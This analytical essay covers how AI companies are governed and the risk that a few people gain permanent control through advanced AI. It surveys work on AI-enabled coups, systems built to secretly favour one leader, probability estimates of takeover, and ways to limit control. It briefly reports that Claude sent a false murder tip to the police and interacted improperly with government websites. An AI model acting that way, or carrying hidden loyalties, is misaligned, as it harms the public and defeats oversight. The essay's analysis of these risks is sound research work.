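Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared three companies for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI has been a non-profit, then a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but she concludes that they all follow the market in the end and put financial interest first when it conflicts with that aim. Her main explanation is that building AI takes so much capital that every company has to keep investors willing to fund it.

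OpenAI's history supports her, since its leaders changed the structure more than once to raise money. If leaders change a structure whenever it becomes expensive, it can't do much to bind them. But the Pentagon dispute counts against the claim that companies settle every conflict in favor of money, unless Anthropic expected to profit from its stand. Three companies in the same race are also a weak test of structure, because competition may push them all in the same direction. A trust might matter a good deal in an industry where falling a few months behind did less harm to a company.

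Anthropic presents its trust as a way to ensure that managers balance profit with the public benefit, and OpenAI's agreement with California gives a committee of the non-profit control over safety decisions. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI risk, thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to write that way whatever its leaders intend, so a prospectus is better evidence of legal powers than of motives.

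By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This is Carlsmith's easier case, in which competitors might all prefer a slower race but none can slow down first without falling behind. A better leader or a stronger trust at one company would not be enough to solve that problem.

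### Promises in the autumn of 2026

The companies' own answer is to regulate themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Trump endorsed a basic framework under which AI companies would police themselves and perhaps each other. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company were working on different versions in October. Participation is voluntary, so a company can leave when keeping its promises becomes expensive, which is when they would matter.

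Several leaders also promised to share their wealth. Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, worth $100 billion at a company value of $2 trillion. Including earlier pledges by founders and employees, about a fifth of Anthropic's shares are now meant for the public good. Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX, at a cost of about $10.5 billion. Altman suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI.

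These pledges would give away money but very little power. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1 percent of the general vote however many ordinary shares they give away, because their special share carries that percentage by itself. The shares of Musk's children would not let anyone vote him out. The pledges may still be some evidence of motives, since a leader who wanted only wealth would be unlikely to make and keep them. But a leader who wanted power could easily give up the money.

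The leaders disagree about whether outsiders should be able to stop them. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems. Altman told an interviewer in August that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI, and that fear of the technology could lead people to trade away too much liberty (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Both men run companies that would gain or lose from such rules, so their positions are weak evidence of good intentions.

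The government has made some demands of the companies. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. Trump had endorsed the voluntary system weeks earlier, but the White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional".

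## Arguments and forecasts about leaders who control advanced AI

Sam Altman kept his job at OpenAI in 2023 because more than 700 employees backed him. The same employees could have forced him out by refusing to work for him. If AI systems had been doing the employees' jobs, neither Altman nor the board would have needed to care what the employees thought.

No leader has yet controlled AI as advanced as the kind discussed here, so the evidence about such leaders consists of arguments and subjective probability estimates. Nobody can check these estimates against a long record of past cases, as weather forecasters can with theirs. Readers can still check whether each step of an argument fits what is known about past leaders, and how much an estimate changes when one of its assumptions changes.

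Most of the arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. They also assume that engineers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If engineers fail, the systems might take control themselves, and it would matter much less who had been in charge.

### Rulers who need fewer people

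Popper pointed out that even the most powerful tyrant depends on henchmen. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Armies now need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, all of whom can refuse orders, resign or strike. If a president who wants to cancel an election needs forty senior people to cooperate, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, all forty will comply only about 13 percent of the time. If obedient AI systems replaced all but three of them, the figure would rise to about 86 percent.

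Davidson and his colleagues think AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project might have its systems built to secretly favour one person while appearing impartial. Or a few officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidents' power, and that AI removes those constraints.

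Autocrats now lose office at a rate of about 10 percent a year, not counting natural deaths. If AI let them prevent nine in ten of those losses, the rate would fall to 1 percent, and most would die in office. Their rule might continue even after death, because AI systems could keep pursuing the goals they had set.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers charity, notes that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. The leaders of a company that needed only a few hundred would have far fewer people to persuade. Governments would also have less reason to look after citizens if AI companies paid most of the taxes, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagined a rich country that still holds elections, where voters can remove the president but not the few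 people who decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone hears.

An AI company might become powerful enough to escape its government's control. Cotra (2026) says in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top few companies have been within months of each other. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's systems to protect them from those same systems.

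Other effects of AI could make leaders easier to remove. The economist Lionel Page suggests in *AI and democracy* (2026) that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This would help voters spot bad leaders, but in the Metaketa trials, information about politicians' records hardly changed how people voted. AI checks might have more effect if journalists and opposition parties used them in public. 80,000 Hours adds that AI progress may be slower than some expect, and that competition may keep good systems spread among many groups.

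### How likely a small group is to take control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem in time. He wrote the paper in November 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

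Torges gave each of several routes to control a range of probabilities, such as 2 to 10 percent for an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. He then added up the midpoints, which makes sense because only one group can end up in control. He set the ranges by intuition and with a simple model, but the model's inputs were also intuitive guesses.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Besides the autocracy that overtakes its rivals, the largest route is a deal between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. Torges gives company leaders about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and stop it. The US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk fits this view, though Anthropic had nothing like the lead that Cotra worries about.

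The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Torges assumed a 70 percent chance that one country gains a decisive advantage over all others, and used this figure for nearly every route. Halving it would cut the total by nearly half. The 23 percent is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved in time. A person who gave the first an 80 percent chance and the second a 50 percent chance would put the overall probability at about 9 percent. On the other hand, Torges left out futures in which power becomes concentrated without anyone seizing it.

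### The case that secure power would improve a ruler

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks rule by one person with a superintelligent AI would probably turn out well. He defended this view in a 2026 debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other, and then published both essays.

Herd starts from the belief that most people wish others more good than harm. He thinks this is also true of most powerful people, though he accepts they are somewhat worse than average.

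Herd blames much of the cruelty of past rulers on competition. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he had reason to strike first. Wealth was scarce too, and rulers got it by taking it from others. Herd thinks the Russian nobles who kept serfs, for example, were mostly selfish, not sadistic, and that freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles.

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would not have to fear being overthrown. Machines would also produce so much that a ruler who cared even slightly about strangers could make them all rich by giving away a tiny share of the output.

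Herd also argues that many of the deaths under dictators came from ignorance. In the late 1950s the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production in later years. An AI adviser, with no career to protect, could have warned Khrushchev. Herd expects that decades or centuries of honest advice, and of hearing criticism in complete safety, would gradually improve a ruler's values.

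He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent. These figures would easily pass the earlier test for a permanent ruler, which in its first example required the chance of a bad choice to be below one third.

But that test treats all bad rulers as equally bad. Suppose a year under a good ruler is worth 1 and a year under an ordinary bad one is worth 0, so the competitive system averages two thirds. If a permanent ruler has a 10 percent chance of being very bad and is otherwise good, permanent rule does worse on average when a year under the very bad ruler is worth less than about −2.3. If the chance is 1 percent, the threshold is about −32. A year under a sadist with unlimited power might be worth less than either threshold.

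Herd instead compares a single ruler with a world in which many people each control AI that can invent weapons and build better AI. He thinks that world would be even more dangerous. He would prefer that nobody build such systems until people understand them better, and cousin_it would also rather not build them.

### Evidence for and against each step

**Goodwill.** Herd's optimism depends on the person who takes control being fairly ordinary. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about leaders with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or manipulative traits. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and suggest that such people may be over-represented among leaders because they crave power and are good at getting it. In ordinary organisations, Karen Landay and colleagues found only a slight link between psychopathic traits and becoming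 a leader. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen wider dangers, such as war and extremism, "fairly weak".

A seizure of power might select for bad motives much more strongly than an ordinary career does. Suppose 5 percent of the people who could take control are malevolent. If half of them would take it, but only 5 percent of the others would, about a third of those who took control would be malevolent. Herd replies that an AI adviser might convince decent people to take control before somebody worse did. If a quarter of the decent people agreed, the malevolent share would fall to about 10 percent, the top of his range. His estimate therefore depends on how many decent people would seize power.

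**Competition.** Several findings about real rulers support the idea that insecurity makes them cruel. Most personalist rulers face exile, prison or death after losing power, and Burke found that autocrats purge fewer opponents when growth is strong. But when Bendahan and colleagues put students in charge of groups, the students faced no rivals and still took more money when they had more power. Herd could reply that a superintelligence would make money plentiful.

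cousin_it argues that the gap in power matters more than the ruler's situation. King Leopold II of Belgium governed Belgians fairly well while his agents brutalised the people of the Congo. This is a useful comparison because the ruler's character was the same in both places. It can't separate power from greed, though, since Leopold wanted Congolese rubber.

**Security and plenty.** cousin_it's next example is meant to cover a ruler who doesn't need anyone's work. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it drove them off their land. Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, whereas a ruler with access to other planets would have plenty. cousin_it doubts that people would do well even then, because the ruler might prefer to create new beings and neglect the existing ones. A generous ruler might also impose a religion or an ideology on everyone.

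A reader of the debate argued that wealth wouldn't stop a dictator from wanting to control opinion, because people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that social standing would still matter, but said that a ruler could most easily become popular by giving people what they want. He thinks forced admiration would be a minor flaw in an otherwise excellent world.

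**Honest advice.** AI advisers might be more honest with a ruler than human ones, because they need not fear losing a job or a life, and this could reduce Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. cousin_it expects rulers to demand flattery anyway and cites the US government's refusal to accept Anthropic's restrictions on its AI. That dispute is weak evidence, because an adviser can obey every order and still tell the truth. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember having done so, but he admits that people tend to avoid those who ask them painful questions.

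**Growth over time.** Althaus and Baumann cite research that malevolent traits stay fairly stable through life, which suggests that rulers are unlikely to outgrow them. Another reader of the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent and that moral progress usually comes from hardship. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets everything from an AI and faces challenges only on request. That child would be unlikely to become a wise adult, and an adult with unlimited power might not improve either.

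Jones and Olken found no sign that long-serving rulers had become better or worse for growth. All of those rulers could still lose power, so Herd can argue the result doesn't apply to the kind he has in mind.

### Evidence about a ruler who has never existed

Herd answers most of the historical evidence in the same way. He says no ruler has ever been safe from rivals, free of scarcity and able to get honest answers all at once, so past rulers' cruelty is little evidence of how a ruler with all three would behave. This weakens the case against his view, but it also leaves him with no example of secure power making someone kinder. He relies instead on general psychology, and he calls his conclusions uncertain.

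Rulers who are only partly secure could still provide some evidence, because if security improves rulers, they should behave better as their position becomes safer. Researchers could check whether monarchs whose succession nobody disputed treated prisoners and minorities better than monarchs who faced rival claimants. Burke's finding about purges is a start, but faster growth gives a ruler more money as well as more security, and either could explain the finding.

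A study could also separate the effects of security and power by giving every leader the same powers and telling only half of them that the group could vote them out. If Herd is right about fear, the secure leaders should be more generous. If sanctioning matters more, they should take more, as Brazilian mayors did when they couldn't run again.

People who already use AI advisers could provide evidence about the last steps of his argument. A company could record whether its executives ask their AI advisers for criticism, and whether they switch to a more flattering system after getting it. Executives who switch after criticism of a sales forecast are unlikely to welcome criticism of a plan for all of humanity.

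None of these tests can reproduce absolute power, and a real trial of it might be impossible to reverse. Suppose good results raised someone's confidence in a candidate from 80 to 95 percent. This would be a reason to give the candidate more responsibility for a while, but a much weaker reason to make the position permanent, because there would still be a 5 percent chance of a mistake, which could then last for ever.

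### How many people should share control

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should hold power if the future is to go nearly as well as possible, assuming that their values differ as much as those of randomly chosen people.

One reason is that people with the right values may be rare. The argument imagines an auction of the resources of space after superintelligence arrives. Most people want a pleasant life near home and don't bid for distant galaxies. A few people would use those galaxies to do as much good as possible, and the argument calls them bodhisattvas, after the Buddhist term. Rivals want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as keeping them untouched. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the share of the possible value that the world achieves is

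B / (B + R)

The table gives the results if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| People who share power | Chance that at least one is a bodhisattva | Average share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

These figures depend on a guess about how common bodhisattvas are, which could be anywhere from one in four people to one in a million. If one in four people is a bodhisattva, a group of 25 would almost certainly include one. Herd is even more optimistic, since he expects most people to arrive at similar, generous values after enough reflection. If he is right, the number of people who hold power matters much less.

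Forethought's other reasons don't require exceptional people. Suppose everyone cares mostly about a private project but also gives a small weight m to something that all of them value, such as reducing suffering. One person who gives up a unit of the private project for the shared one loses 1 and gains only m. If N people agree to do it together, each gains N × m, so the deal is worth making when

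N ≥ 1/m

With a weight of one thousandth, it takes at least 1,000 people. Powerholders with different views can also challenge each other, while a lone ruler surrounded by flatterers would go unchallenged. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

Sharing power among more people also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy things. If any one person could ruin everything, Forethought estimates that sharing power more widely would help only up to about 10,000 people. It considers it unlikely that one person would have such power, and warns that its numbers are rough guesses. The estimate leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to bring worse people to power. Forethought thinks that including these would favour spreading power more widely.

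Herd's main objection to giving many people powerful AI is the danger of destruction. cousin_it replies that defences will improve too, since other people's AI could cure a new virus or stop a cyberattack. Herd answers that defence would have to win against every new kind of weapon. If there were ten kinds and defence had a 95 percent chance of beating each, it would beat all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

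But people can share control of AI without each having a separate copy. Ten thousand people could elect the board that supervises one system, much as citizens share control of an army. Herd thinks a small group would be safer than one ruler, and safer still if the public directed it. His argument for concentrating AI in few hands therefore gives weaker support to letting one person command it.

### Proposals for limiting control

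Many of the proposals concern whom AI systems obey. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse and enforce them with technical safeguards. Cotra would require companies to train their systems to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Such systems would refuse to help with an illegal coup but would offer less protection against a president who changes the law first, as most presidents who evaded term limits did. A rule like Cotra's therefore also has to specify who can change what the systems obey.

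Other proposals would keep any one person from having sole access to advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies share their best systems with several other organisations, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Cotra proposes that companies let anyone buy any model they use internally. This would make it harder for a company to build up a secret lead, but would also spread dangerous abilities more widely, which Herd fears.

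Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours having governments run the leading AI project, because corporate governance was not designed or tested for political power. By default, the chief executive or the company's own governance would control a privately built system. But Torges expects most of the danger to involve heads of government, so a state project would need courts, a legislature or other countries to supervise it. Without that supervision, a president might gain the power that the project's supporters want to keep from a chief executive.

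All of these rules require outsiders to check that companies follow them. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and Cotra thinks a third party would have to verify compliance. Current arrangements are much weaker. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority power to receive reports or impose penalties. OpenAI's directors said they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, and an audit that reports only to directors may run into the same problem.

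Althaus and Baumann also propose testing whether candidates for powerful posts have malevolent traits, using measures that a clever person can't fake. No such measure exists yet. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches four of them but wrongly rejects a tenth of the others. Just over 1 percent of those who pass would be malevolent, compared with 5 percent of all candidates, but more than two thirds of those rejected would not be malevolent. A government could also abuse the test to discredit its opponents.

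80,000 Hours thinks that limits on control could win wide support because, even among powerful people, most would lose if a rival took everything. They have the strongest reason to agree to such limits while nobody knows who that rival would be.

Fixed terms could limit the damage from a leader whom the other safeguards failed to stop. For example, a president's authority to command military AI might expire every two years unless the legislature renewed it. If the authority expired, the systems would stop accepting that president's orders. Unlike an ordinary term limit, a renewable term would let the legislature keep a good leader. This would work only if the president could neither change the expiry date nor replace the people who control the part of the system that enforces it.
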